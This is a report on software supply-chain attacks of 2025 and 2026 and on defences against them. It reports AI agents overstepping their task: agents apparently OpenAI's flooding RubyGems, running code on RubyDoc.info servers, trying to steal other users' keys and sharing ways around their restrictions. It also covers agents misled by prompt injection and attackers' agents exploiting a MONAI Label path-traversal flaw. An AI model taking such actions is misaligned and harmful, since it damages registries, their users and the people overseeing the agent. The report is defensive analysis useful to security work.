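Most of what is known about Claude's reasoning comes from Anthropic's reading of its own records. The company planned to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run. It was also arranging a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the transcripts and could sample responses from the relevant models to check whether Claude's written reasoning supports the account of a mistaken belief.

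### The flood of uploads to RubyGems

The events at RubyGems began before Anthropic's review, but nobody publicly connected them to AI agents until September. Ruby programmers call their packages gems. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, give this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 5 | First upload that the researchers attribute to an OpenAI agent |
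| May 11–12 | More than 2,000 uploads |
| May 12 | RubyGems suspends new registrations |
| May 13 | RubyGems says the flood has stopped and removes more than 500 malicious packages |
| May 16 | RubyGems reopens registration |
| May 26–27 | Five more uploads |
| June 18 | 83 more uploads |

The researchers' total counts submissions, while RubyGems' total counts the packages it removed as malicious. Neither measures how many users were infected. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported at the time that the target appeared to be RubyGems itself. Some packages took much longer to classify than the first ones took to remove. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), a record of one package on the researchers' list, dates from July 7.

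The purpose of the packages puzzled the first investigators. In May, Socket found that many contained public information about council meetings in the London boroughs of Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth. It considered several explanations, including spam, an experimental worm and a program using RubyGems to store the data it had collected.

Adlam explains in *RubyGems May Attack* that the agents obtained this information through RubyDoc.info, a separate website that automatically builds documentation for gems. Its documentation tool can run a script that comes with the gem. The agents published gems whose scripts fetched pages from the council websites, and RubyDoc.info ran the scripts when it built the documentation. The agents then published the results in new gems.

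This worked without anyone installing the packages. RubyDoc.info ran each script in a container isolated from the rest of the server, but the container had internet access, so the agents could use it to visit other websites. Like the security company's scanner, RubyDoc.info ran a package's code when it only needed to examine the package.

The agents also tried to steal other users' RubyGems keys. Because of a caching mistake, RubyGems could send one user's sign-in response, including the key, to somebody else for up to an hour. According to Adlam, RubyGems fixed this on July 9 and cancelled the older type of key that the mistake exposed. A thief could have used such a key to publish new versions of the owner's gems, but not to replace existing versions.

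It is uncertain whether the attempts succeeded. RubyGems said in September that it had found no evidence of success. CyberScoop's *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems* (2026) reports that Colby Swandale, RubyGems' technical lead, called an initial review of the access logs limited and inconclusive. A later upload does not prove that a key was stolen, because the code used a key already stored in the package when it failed to find somebody else's.

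### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages, without OpenAI's internal records. They offer several kinds of evidence of varying strength.

Hundreds of package names contained "oai", 15 packages gave "oai" as their author, and another listed a contact address beginning with "openai". Anyone could have chosen these details, including somebody trying to blame OpenAI. An AI-text detector classified the packages it checked as entirely AI-generated, but that result would not show whose model wrote them.

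The packages' similarity to another incident is more convincing evidence. In May, agents had used a German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions during a web-research task, and OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the June packages accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The link is less direct for the much larger May flood, which accessed different files of a similar kind. But 1,397 packages mentioned a service for retrieving web pages that the wiki agents had used heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a commentary on the report of the same name, also considers the overlap the strongest evidence.

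OpenAI's response supports part of the attribution. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company's agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", but that it had not been able to verify the specific claims about malicious packages or exploitation. CyberScoop went further than the spokesperson in its subheading, which states that OpenAI confirmed its agents were behind the campaign. Adlam reports that RubyGems could not establish from its own evidence who was responsible.

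OpenAI's agents very likely made at least some of the uploads, but the public evidence does not show that they made all of them.

The agents' task of collecting public council documents was harmless, but their methods were not benign. They ran code on another organisation's servers and tried to obtain other people's keys, and the flood of packages kept new users from registering for four days. Some packages contained files with names such as "hack.rb" and "evil.rb", which the researchers take to mean that the agents regarded their work as hacking. At the least, a simple search for such names in the agents' output could have raised an alarm.

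### What a registry can check when the publisher is an agent

A registry receives files from an account with a valid credential and usually cannot tell whether a person or an agent prepared them. Knowing would not show whether the package is safe. Developers already use agents to write and release legitimate software, so banning agents would affect honest publishers, while dishonest ones could evade the ban by not disclosing their use of agents.

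Registries can make it harder to open accounts. CyberScoop reports that the RubyGems agents used disposable email addresses and a flaw that let them obtain keys without confirming an address. RubyGems has fixed that flaw. In the PyPI case, email providers delayed Claude for a while by requiring a phone number, which PyPI did not. A registry that required one would also deter some volunteers, and an agent could still pass if its operator supplied a number.

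Limits on registrations and uploads work against floods of new accounts and packages. After the May attack, RubyGems planned to tighten its limits on new accounts and add a firewall, according to SecurityWeek. These measures would do little against a publisher like Claude, which needed only one account and one package.

Trusted publishing would not have identified Claude as an agent either, because an agent can set up a workflow in its own repository, as the attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills did. Asking a person to approve each release offers more protection for established packages, as long as the agent cannot approve releases itself. For a new package, however, the person approving the release may be the attacker.

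Checking a package's behavior works for both human and automated publishers. PyPI's systems caught Claude's package, but only after other machines had run it. A registry could hold packages from new accounts until it has checked them, but this would delay legitimate releases.

AI companies have records that registries lack, so they can search for uploads by their agents and tell the registry which accounts the agents used. Anthropic gave PyPI technical details of its package after finding the incident. According to CyberScoop, the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' role in the May flood. Willison argues that, if so, OpenAI either failed to find the activity in its logs or found it and decided not to tell RubyGems.

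## How far these attacks depend on unpatched or zero-day flaws

Most of the main supply-chain attacks of 2025 and 2026 did not exploit an unpatched flaw. The attackers usually had someone else's credentials or found a build workflow that would run an outsider's code.

The table sorts 30 attacks by the weakness that first let the attacker in.

| Way in | Attacks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or exposed credential | Trivy's second compromise, LiteLLM, telnyx and axios (March 2026); lightning (April); Mistral, @antv, Nx Console and the durabletask package (May); the durabletask repository (June); keyv (August); LiteLLM again and Cursor's marketplace (October) | 13 |
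| Unsafe setting | Amazon Q (July 2025); Nx (August 2025); Trivy and hackerbot-claw's other targets (February 2026); elementary-data (April); TanStack and RubyDoc.info (May); openapi-react-query-codegen (August); the security company's scanner that ran Claude's package (2026) | 8 |
| Misled agent | ClawHub skills (January and February 2026); Cline and PromptMink (February); the cloned Paperclip skills (July); the AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder (October) | 5 |
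| Unknown flaw | OpenAI's copy of Artifactory (May to July 2026); Hugging Face's dataset loader (July); MONAI Label (September) | 3 |
| Known but unpatched flaw | Artifactory servers that customers ran themselves (from late August 2026) | 1 |

Several attacks combined these weaknesses. At Cline, a misled model probably gave the attacker access to a shared cache, and a token that Cline had failed to revoke then allowed an unauthorised release. OpenAI's models used both unknown flaws and exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face. The numbers also depend on whether related attacks are counted separately. The March attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx both followed from the compromise of Trivy, so counting all three as one would shorten the first row.

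Some of the unsafe settings were also programming errors. The elementary-data workflow inserted a stranger's comment into a command, which most people would call a flaw if it were in a commercial product. The table counts it as a setting because only the project could fix it, and the people who installed its packages had nothing to patch.

The table probably understates the importance of known flaws, because it covers only attacks that somebody investigated and described publicly. When an attacker breaks into one company's outdated server, outsiders often learn only that somebody is exploiting the flaw. In 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added several flaws in AI tools and build software to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

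### Malicious releases of sound software

The attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM, axios and TanStack's packages did not need a flaw in any of those libraries. A tool that checks installed packages against a list of known flaws would not have flagged these versions until somebody discovered they were malicious.

A CVE number can refer to a malicious release rather than a coding flaw, as it did with Amazon Q's extension. Counting every CVE as a coding flaw will therefore overestimate how often attackers needed such a flaw.

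Strictly, a "zero-day" is an unknown flaw, but some people also use the term for malware that no detection tool has seen before. LiteLLM 1.82.8 was a zero-day only in the looser sense. Its malicious code was new, but the attacker uploaded it with a valid token and did not exploit an unknown flaw in PyPI, Python or LiteLLM.

The two kinds of zero-day also differ in how long they last. New malware goes unnoticed until somebody examines the release or sees what it does, which took minutes for Nx Console and three weeks for the Paperclip skills. Once a registry deletes a malicious release, nobody else can install it from there. A previously unknown flaw can remain open long after its discovery, because the maker has to release a fix and every user then has to install it.

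### Why flaws in AI tools attract attackers

A flaw matters most in a program that strangers can reach or send files to, especially if the program has broad permissions. Many AI tools are like this. Hugging Face's loader ran on machines that held cloud credentials, and it opened datasets that anyone could upload. A LiteLLM server holds keys for several model providers, and some owners leave the server open to the internet without a secure login.

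Many AI tools also begin as research software. Jack (2026) notes in *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* that a research group can start the medical-imaging server MONAI Label with a single command on its own workstation. The university's IT department may then not know the server exists and so leave it out of regular updates.

A flaw deep inside a dependency is usually much less useful to an attacker. Li and colleagues found that an agent's input could reach very few of the known flaws in the dependencies of ClawHub skills. By contrast, anyone who could connect to a MONAI Label server could reach the flaw there.

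### How AI agents broke into MONAI Label

MONAI Label uses AI models to help radiologists and researchers mark up medical images. It is a separate program from MONAI, the wider framework for medical-imaging AI.

On September 10, 2026, Amazon's security researchers found an attacker's control panel that was open on the internet without a password. The panel belonged to Cairn, an open-source framework that directs AI agents to test systems by attacking them. It contained the attacker's prompts, the agents' settings and a history of their actions, so Amazon could reconstruct the campaign.

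The operator had given the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. The campaign began on September 8 and lasted about 48 hours. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the attempts failed. The agents took 148 steps over roughly 16 hours against one university's database without getting in. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that they tried Log4Shell, a widely known flaw from 2021. On another university's server, they tested more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over more than six hours, also without success.

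The third target ran MONAI Label, which by default requires no login. The server lets users upload images and name them. It added each name to the path of its storage folder without checking that the result was still inside the folder. This mistake, called path traversal, let a stranger write files elsewhere on the machine. The agents mapped the server's functions and tested the upload feature, and after about 11 minutes they were writing files to the server.

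The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) explains that the agents took control of the machine in a separate session, which the 11 minutes do not include, although some summaries suggest they do. The agents used the flaw to plant a file that Python runs at startup, much as the malicious LiteLLM releases had done. They then used one of the server's training functions to start a new Python process, which ran the planted file and connected to the attacker with root access, meaning full control of the machine.

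The flaw lets an attacker write files with the permissions of the account that runs the server, so it does not give root access by itself. The new process ran as root, which suggests that the university had started MONAI Label from a root account. Under a limited account, the same attack could still have run code and stolen research data, but the attacker would have needed another weakness to take over the whole machine.

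A human operator chose the targets and the goal, and the agents chose their own methods. The operator later gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same software, and directed them to other machines there (Lakshmanan, 2026, *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day*). Greig writes that the attacker breached this university too. The Hacker News reports that Amazon believes this but has not confirmed it.

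Amazon has high confidence that the MONAI Label flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, bug report, advisory or database entry for it. Somebody else could have known about the flaw and kept it secret, but users would have been equally unprotected. Amazon links the operator to China with only moderate confidence, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, the panel's time zone and the choice of targets. It has not named a group or established that a government was involved.

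CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief for the investigation, warned that such an agent works "faster than many security operations centers can manually triage an alert." The speed depended heavily on the target. The same agents failed for 16 hours against a different server, whereas MONAI Label contained a common kind of mistake and required no login. A skilled person who looked for the flaw might also have found it quickly. The agents' advantage was that the operator could give them a list of servers and leave them running overnight.

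AI had helped to find and exploit unknown flaws before this. OpenAI's models had been using flaws in Artifactory since May. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that in the same month, Google discovered an AI-developed zero-day exploit that a criminal group planned to use on a large scale, and warned the software's maker before the attacks began. Other attackers also use Cairn. Greig reports that Google saw it in intrusions at US aerospace companies, and that the security company Gambit documented a criminal group using it against online retailers.

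The university was exposed because it ran MONAI Label, another group's software, which had a flaw that neither the university nor, as far as the record shows, the maintainers knew about. Nobody tampered with the software, so the attack differed from the supply-chain attacks on LiteLLM and TanStack.

### The fix for MONAI Label

A fixed version now exists. The main dates, all in 2026, were:

| Date | Event |
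|---|---|
| September 8–10 | The agents attack the universities |
| October 19 | The maintainers add a fix to the public source code |
| November 18 | They publish a security advisory |
| November 20 | Amazon publishes its report |
| November 22 | The maintainers release version 0.8.6, the first with the fix |
| November 23 | CISA adds the flaw, CVE-2026-133968, to its catalogue |
| November 25 | The maintainers release version 0.8.8, which fixes two more critical flaws |
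| November 26 | US federal agencies reach CISA's deadline to act |

For 34 days after the maintainers fixed the flaw in the source code, the newest version on PyPI was still 0.8.5, from 2024. During that time, an attacker who followed the project could have learned about the flaw by reading the fix. The delay also explains why news reports differed. Greig wrote on November 20 that the maintainers had fixed the flaw, referring to the source code, while The Hacker News wrote the next day that users still had no fixed version to install.

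The first fixed release came more than ten weeks after the attack, and users could not have shortened that wait by updating more promptly. They could, however, turn on the login and keep untrusted users off the server's network. According to the project's documentation, MONAI Label is not meant to be exposed to the internet. A login would have stopped strangers, but Jack notes that anyone with an ordinary annotator's account could still have exploited the flaw.

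Users should install 0.8.8 or later, even though 0.8.6 fixes CVE-2026-133968 and a similar mistake in how the server unpacked uploaded archives. Neither version removes files an intruder has already planted, so owners of servers that strangers could reach also have to look for signs of a break-in.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Attackers can often work out a flaw's details by comparing the code before and after a fix. The flaws below, all from 2026, show how much the time to exploitation can vary. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue when it has evidence of exploitation, which may be some time after the first attack, so intervals based on its listings are upper limits on the time to first exploitation.

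| Flaw | Published | Earliest dated sign of exploitation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2026-85706 | September 10 | Attempts early on September 11 | Hours |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-82329 | August 28 | Canadian advisory of September 1 | At most 4 days |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-42018 | August 12 | CISA listing of September 11 | At most 30 days |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-42016 | July 27 | CISA listing of September 11 | At most 46 days |
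| MONAI Label, CVE-2026-133968 | November 18 | Attack of September 8–10 | About 10 weeks before publication |

CVE-2026-82329 was the most dangerous of the Artifactory flaws. According to JFrog, in the default setup it could give administrator access, without a login, to anyone who could reach the server over the network. An attacker with that access to a package proxy could have begun a supply-chain attack. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports of exploitation but does not describe what the attackers did with their access.

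JFrog disclosed 43 Artifactory flaws in four batches between July 27 and August 28. This flaw was in the last batch, so administrators who had installed the July fixes were still exposed to it. Companies that ran their own copy of Artifactory had to update it repeatedly within five weeks, even though their builds depended on it. JFrog offered a temporary settings change for customers who could not upgrade quickly.

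Companies running their own servers for GitLab, a platform that stores code and runs build workflows, had even less time to patch. CVE-2026-85706 let strangers read files, possibly including passwords and tokens, from those servers. GitLab released the fix on September 10, and by early the next day decoy servers run by the security company watchTowr were recording attempts to exploit the flaw, according to Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. The Hacker News' *GitLab CVSS 10 File-Read Flaw Draws In-the-Wild Probes After Disclosure* (2026) describes these attempts as probes. They show that attackers were searching for vulnerable servers, but not that they had stolen data from a real one.

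CyberExperts reports that CISA also added CVE-2026-66384 to its catalogue. This is the flaw behind the altered container image in the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The listing may refer to that incident, later attacks by criminals, or both.

CISA has also confirmed attacks on flaws in two popular AI tools. thenote.app's *CISA Adds Two Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to Catalog* lists CVE-2026-42271 in LiteLLM, and its *CISA Adds Three Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to Catalog* lists CVE-2026-55255 in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents and applications. The notices don't show how soon the attacks began after the flaws were published.

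Unlike the malicious releases of March and October, the LiteLLM flaw was in LiteLLM's genuine code, so someone who avoided those releases by keeping an older version could still be vulnerable. According to the Langflow notice, US agencies must check for a break-in before they install a fix, since attackers may already have used the flaw to get in.

### When the maker says nothing is wrong

Attackers can also exploit behaviour that a product's maker considers correct. The maker may then not release a fix, and without one, a scanner that looks for outdated versions can't detect the problem. Makers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. AWS treated the commands in project settings as one, but other toolmakers did not.

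The dispute over the local transport in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is similar. An agent can connect to an MCP server over a network or start one on its own machine. To start a local server, the agent's software runs a command stored in the settings, then exchanges messages directly with the server.

In April 2026, researchers at OX Security argued that this design was unsafe because the software ran whatever command the settings contained, even one that did not start an MCP server. Anyone who could change the settings could therefore run any program. Anthropic, which created the protocol, answered that this was expected behaviour and declined to change it. In its view, developers who build on MCP have to check what goes into the settings.

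Anthropic's position is reasonable for a developer's own laptop, because starting a local program requires running a command, and a person who can edit the settings can usually run commands anyway. It is less convincing for a web application that lets users add MCP servers through a form. If the form accepts a command to start a local server, a remote user can run code on the company's machine. Prompt injection creates a similar risk if an agent can edit its own MCP settings, because text on a web page might cause it to add a harmful command.

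The main argument for OX Security's position is that a restriction in the shared MCP software could protect many applications at once. But almost any program can be a legitimate MCP server, so a short list of permitted commands would break some valid uses. Without such a restriction, each application's developers have to decide who may add a local server and which commands it may run, and some will get this wrong.

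Users have little control over those decisions and often cannot see them. An organisation that runs an application with MCP support can still turn off local servers it does not need, stop agents from editing the settings, and run the application under an account with few permissions. An ordinary user has to rely on the developer or refuse to add a server whose command they do not understand.

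## Which defences would have stopped which attacks

Installing updates promptly would have stopped few of these attacks. Users of a package can control which releases they install and what those releases can access. It is up to the package's maintainers and the registry to make malicious releases harder to publish.

### Pinning

In March, pinning protected projects whose lockfile was older than the malicious LiteLLM releases, as long as nobody regenerated it during the attack.

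A lockfile protects only the project that contains it. People who install a published library get whatever versions its stated requirements allow. FutureSearch sorted the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM by how they stated that requirement. Only 9% named one safe version, and another 3% set an upper limit that excluded the malicious versions. Most of the rest (59% of the total) set a minimum version and no maximum. Library authors have reason to avoid stricter requirements, since two libraries that require different exact versions of the same package cannot be installed together. The developer who combines libraries in an application therefore has to pin the versions.

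Pinning a dependency to a version number or tag gives weak protection. The attacker who moved trivy-action's tags reached workflows that named a specific version, but not those that named a commit by its hash. PyPI also warns that `pip freeze`, a common way to list a project's packages, records versions without hashes.

Pinning does nothing when a developer or agent adds a new package, and it does not cover editor extensions. It also keeps old flaws in place, as it did in many ClawHub skills.

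### How many installs a malicious release reaches

A simple estimate of exposure multiplies installs per hour by the hours the malicious version was online and by the share of installs that take a new version immediately. PyPI's figures for LiteLLM in March give about 102,000 installs an hour, 2.53 hours online and a share of 40 to 50%. October's attack provides a second test, using the install rate from pepy.tech's *litellm* page, which shows 114 million downloads in the 30 days to December 5.

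| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Installs per hour | 102,000 | 158,000 |
| Hours online on PyPI | 2.53 | 1.72 |
| Share taking the newest version | 45% | 45% (assumed from March) |
| Estimated downloads | 116,000 | 122,000 |
| Recorded downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

PyPI worked out the share from the same 119,000 downloads, so the close match for March is not independent confirmation. The share also depends on the install rate. It falls to about a third if we use the 3.4 million daily downloads that Trend Micro cited.

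The estimate for October is two and a half times the recorded figure, which comes from the security company Wiz and is cited by Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The recorded figure implies that only about 18% of installs took the new version. More users may have pinned LiteLLM or adopted release delays after March. The install rate also comes from a later month and may be too high for October. Time of day probably doesn't explain the difference, since both attacks began in the early morning in California. The formula gives a rough idea of scale, and the share of installs that take the new version is its least certain part.

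Installing packages more often also increases the risk. A single install of LiteLLM at a random moment in March had about a 0.3% chance of falling within the 2 hours 32 minutes when malicious versions were available. A build workflow that fetched the newest version every two hours was certain to get a malicious one.

### Release delays

People who use a release delay almost never install a new version immediately, because the installer skips versions younger than a set age. This gives researchers and registries time to find and remove malware. According to Willison (2026), most major package tools, including pnpm, Yarn, uv, npm and pip, added or improved such a setting between September 2025 and April 2026.

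Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, also now waits by default at least three days before proposing an update that is not a security fix, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The delay does not apply when a developer or agent runs an install command directly, so the installer needs its own delay setting.

The evidence for delaying updates comes from reviews of past attacks. Nesbitt (2026) cites a review by William Woodruff in which eight of ten supply-chain attacks lasted less than a week. GitHub cites another review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. Both samples leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and including those would weaken the case for delays. Neither review measured how many infections delays have prevented.

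Waiting three days before installing new versions would have been enough to avoid the LiteLLM, telnyx, axios, Cline and TanStack attacks, because registries or maintainers dealt with the malicious versions within hours. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider agrees about axios and LiteLLM but treats Trivy as a different case, because the attacker changed existing versions. Even a week's delay would not have stopped the Paperclip skills, which stayed online for three weeks. GitHub acknowledges that a delay does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

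If everyone waited before installing new releases, there would be fewer early victims to report attacks. This matters mainly for malware that automated scanners miss, because security companies examine new packages without waiting for users. StepSecurity flagged Cline's unauthorised release in 14 minutes. FutureSearch, however, discovered the LiteLLM attack because one of its laptops installed the release six minutes after publication.

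Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* accepts short delays as a fallback but argues that they cannot identify malicious behaviour. That limitation is real, though Sonatype has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells a product that inspects releases.

### The cost of waiting

A seven-day delay in installing new releases would have kept out a compromised LiteLLM release that was online for two and a half hours. But it would also hold back security fixes for a week, and attackers were probing for September's GitLab flaw within a day of its disclosure.

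LiteLLM's users faced risks from both updating and not updating in the same spring. Staying on version 1.82.6 avoided the March attack but left users with a flaw in how the server checked keys, which could let an attacker insert commands into a database query. LiteLLM fixed that flaw in version 1.83.7. Old versions also remain in use for a long time. Version 1.83.10 had 8.9 million downloads in the latest quarter, according to pepy.tech, although it lacks the 1.84.0 fix for a login bypass that affected some configurations.

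The usual compromise is to exempt security fixes. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, do this by default, according to PyPI. But the exemption works only if the tool can identify a release as a security fix. LiteLLM released the fix for its database flaw before publishing the advisory. In between, a tool that relied on advisories would have treated the fix as an ordinary update, while an attacker could already compare the old and new code.

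An attacker who controls a maintainer's account can also abuse the exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix and persuading people to override the delay. This is less likely to work on tools that act only on an entry in a vulnerability database than on people reading release notes. An exemption is safest when it names the exact fixed version, because switching off the delay for a whole install command also lets in new releases of every other package.

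Since October, LiteLLM has distributed fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers using AI agents can work out an exploit from a public patch before users have upgraded. Early distribution helps organisations with access to the registry, but everyone else gets the fix later and would be exposed if someone in the early group leaked it.

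Vishal Agarwal, a technology executive quoted by ReversingLabs, says "patch fast and pin tight" are "in structural conflict" and recommends choosing between them according to what each dependency can reach. A LiteLLM server that strangers can connect to needs fixes within hours, while a formatting tool that runs only on a developer's laptop can go a week without an update at little risk.

### Blocking install scripts

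Blocking install scripts would have stopped the malicious versions of Nx in August 2025 and of Cline and axios in 2026. It would also have stopped the keyv attack of August 2026, in which the attacker added an install script and two malicious files, according to Raj (2026).

Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the malicious Python releases of the LiteLLM, Mistral and Microsoft packages, whose code ran after installation. JavaScript attackers can also avoid install scripts. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) analysed five malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing software interfaces, which ran their code on import. More attackers will probably run code on import now that npm 12 blocks install scripts by default.

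npm has also added settings that restrict where packages can come from. The Hacker News (2026) reports that developers can now refuse packages from web addresses, local files and local folders, as they already could for Git repositories. Refusing Git repositories could have stopped the TanStack worm, which arrived through an extra dependency at a GitHub address.

Some packages need their scripts, and InfoQ (2026) warns that the new default will break some builds. A developer who responds by approving every script is no better protected than before.

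### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing would have stopped the lightning attack. It would have stopped the unauthorised Cline release too, if Cline's maintainers had also cancelled their old tokens. FutureSearch argues, probably correctly, that it would have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM. But LiteLLM built its software on CircleCI, which PyPI did not list in April as supporting trusted publishing, so LiteLLM would first have had to move its release process to a supported service.

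Trusted publishing offers much less protection against an attacker who can change or start the approved workflow. LiteLLM's second compromise happened this way, as did the June attack on 32 Red Hat packages. According to Unit 42, the attacker in the Red Hat case used an employee's GitHub account to bypass code review and start workflows that requested publishing credentials. If Microsoft's durabletask had relied on trusted publishing, the attacker might simply have run a workflow instead of stealing a token from one.

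Trusted publishing also does not stop someone from deceiving a maintainer, as Adventures in Nodeland's *Why "Trusted Publishing" Can't Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) argues in response to the axios attack.

### The npm trusted publishing flaw

In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's version of trusted publishing that let an attacker publish new versions of somebody else's package without stealing any credentials.

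When a maintainer named a GitHub repository as a package's trusted publisher, npm recorded the repository's address, made up of the owner's name and the repository's name. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity statement it sends to npm, but npm ignored that number until the repository had published the package once. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository before then, somebody else could register the old address and gain the right to publish the package.

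In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, Zorz (2026) reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined monthly downloads. That averages several hundred each, so most were small. Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own packages, and nobody knows whether an attacker used it.

The false release would also have carried a valid provenance attestation naming the attacker's repository. Since that repository had the same address as the maintainer's old one, a check that compared only addresses would have accepted the release.

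Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce a change until October 2. A new trusted publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the repository successfully publishes the package. Publishing ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent number. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that npm stopped accepting publishing requests from workflows triggered by comments. That restriction would have blocked the August attack on openapi-react-query-codegen.

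Bloom says the flaw is more dangerous because AI agents install so many packages. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and nearly 350 on a developer's. Bloom is the only source for these figures. It also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, but an exposed package was not necessarily malicious.

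### Provenance checks

A rule that automatically rejects releases missing a package's usual attestation would have blocked Cline 2.3.0 and could have blocked the malicious Mistral package. It would not have helped with durabletask, which had never published attestations.

TanStack's malicious versions passed provenance checks because they came from the project's real workflow. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September. Comparing a package's contents with its public source code can catch some of these cases, but it takes more work than checking a signature.

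InfoQ notes that many developers want package authors to sign releases themselves, with a key the build workflow never holds. An attacker who controlled only the workflow could not then produce a valid release, though a worm on the author's laptop might steal the key. npm has declined to do this for a decade, arguing that it would deter contributors.

### Short-lived and narrow credentials

Credentials with narrow permissions limit the damage after an attacker gets in, but LiteLLM's security scan in March had far more access than it needed. After the first Shai-Hulud worm, Cullen, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, advised maintainers to keep untrusted code away from publishing credentials altogether.

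LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked more than four months later, when the attacker used it to take the owner's GitHub token. According to Wang, GitHub treats tokens of this type as having already passed two-factor login, so it did not require further confirmation before sensitive changes.

Short-lived credentials help when an attacker doesn't use them immediately. Martin reports that the October attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the upload. A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, although the backdoor repeated the theft every hour and could have collected a newer one. A short lifetime does not protect against code running inside the job. SC Media quotes security engineer Boris Cipot describing attackers who take short-lived tokens inside a build and act as "the trusted build system itself."

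In May, npm cancelled all tokens that could publish without two-factor login, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Some automated releases failed until maintainers replaced their tokens. The reset disabled tokens that thieves had already stolen, but did not prevent them from stealing the replacements.

### Network limits

If a build machine can connect only to a short list of approved addresses, code like the malware planted in LiteLLM in March cannot send stolen secrets to the attacker's server. This is a stronger defence than blocking known bad addresses, which works only after somebody has identified the attack.

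insanitybit (2025) prefers this approach to release delays and argues that developers should assume a dependency may turn malicious, then separate access to the network from access to secrets. A build could download its packages in one step without any secrets, and run the step that needs secrets without internet access. This would protect against malware of any age, but it takes more work to set up than a delay, and some jobs, such as publishing, need both.

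Attackers can get around network limits by using approved services, as the Nx malware did with GitHub and OpenAI's models did with Artifactory. None of the studies of these cases measured how many thefts network limits prevented.

### Isolated machines for agents

If an agent runs in a container or on a separate machine, with no saved passwords, malware has little to steal. This isolation would have limited the damage from the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder if the agent had installed the package.

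In September 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA launched a set of tools to contain and monitor AI agents. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), a commentary by Mario Vuksan of ReversingLabs, explains that one tool runs each agent in a sandbox and enforces the rules from outside the agent's process. Another monitors agents from separate hardware, so an attacker who takes over the main machine cannot switch off the monitoring. ReversingLabs is a partner in the project, and the commentary gives no measurements of how well the tools work.

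Vuksan acknowledges that such rules can determine whether an agent may install a package, but not whether the package is safe. A sandbox also does not protect people who later run the code the agent wrote. In the PromptMink case, the malicious package became part of a cryptocurrency trading program, so it would have left the sandbox with that program and reached machines with real wallets.

### Inspecting packages before use

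Organisations can scan each new release before their package proxy makes it available, and registries can scan everything they publish. PyPI also relies on outside reports, and received the first one about telnyx 1 hour 45 minutes after the upload.

Datadog, which offers free scanning tools, acknowledges that such tools find only the signs of malware their rules describe. Attackers can also hide malware in a format the scanner cannot read. Vuksan describes malicious AI models on Hugging Face in early 2025 that passed a scanner because the attacker had packed them in a type of archive the scanner did not support.

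Most detection rates for commercial products come from their vendors. In the independent experiments on agent skills, detection depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the skill. Scanning also needs an isolated machine, as the security company that ran Claude's package found.

### Human approval

Requiring a second person to approve each release would have stopped the malicious version of Nx Console, unless the attacker had also compromised the approver. In May, npm introduced an option for this called staged publishing, which holds a version submitted by a workflow until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. GitHub recommends combining it with trusted publishing. Staged publishing would have given TanStack's maintainers a chance to reject 84 versions they had not planned to release.

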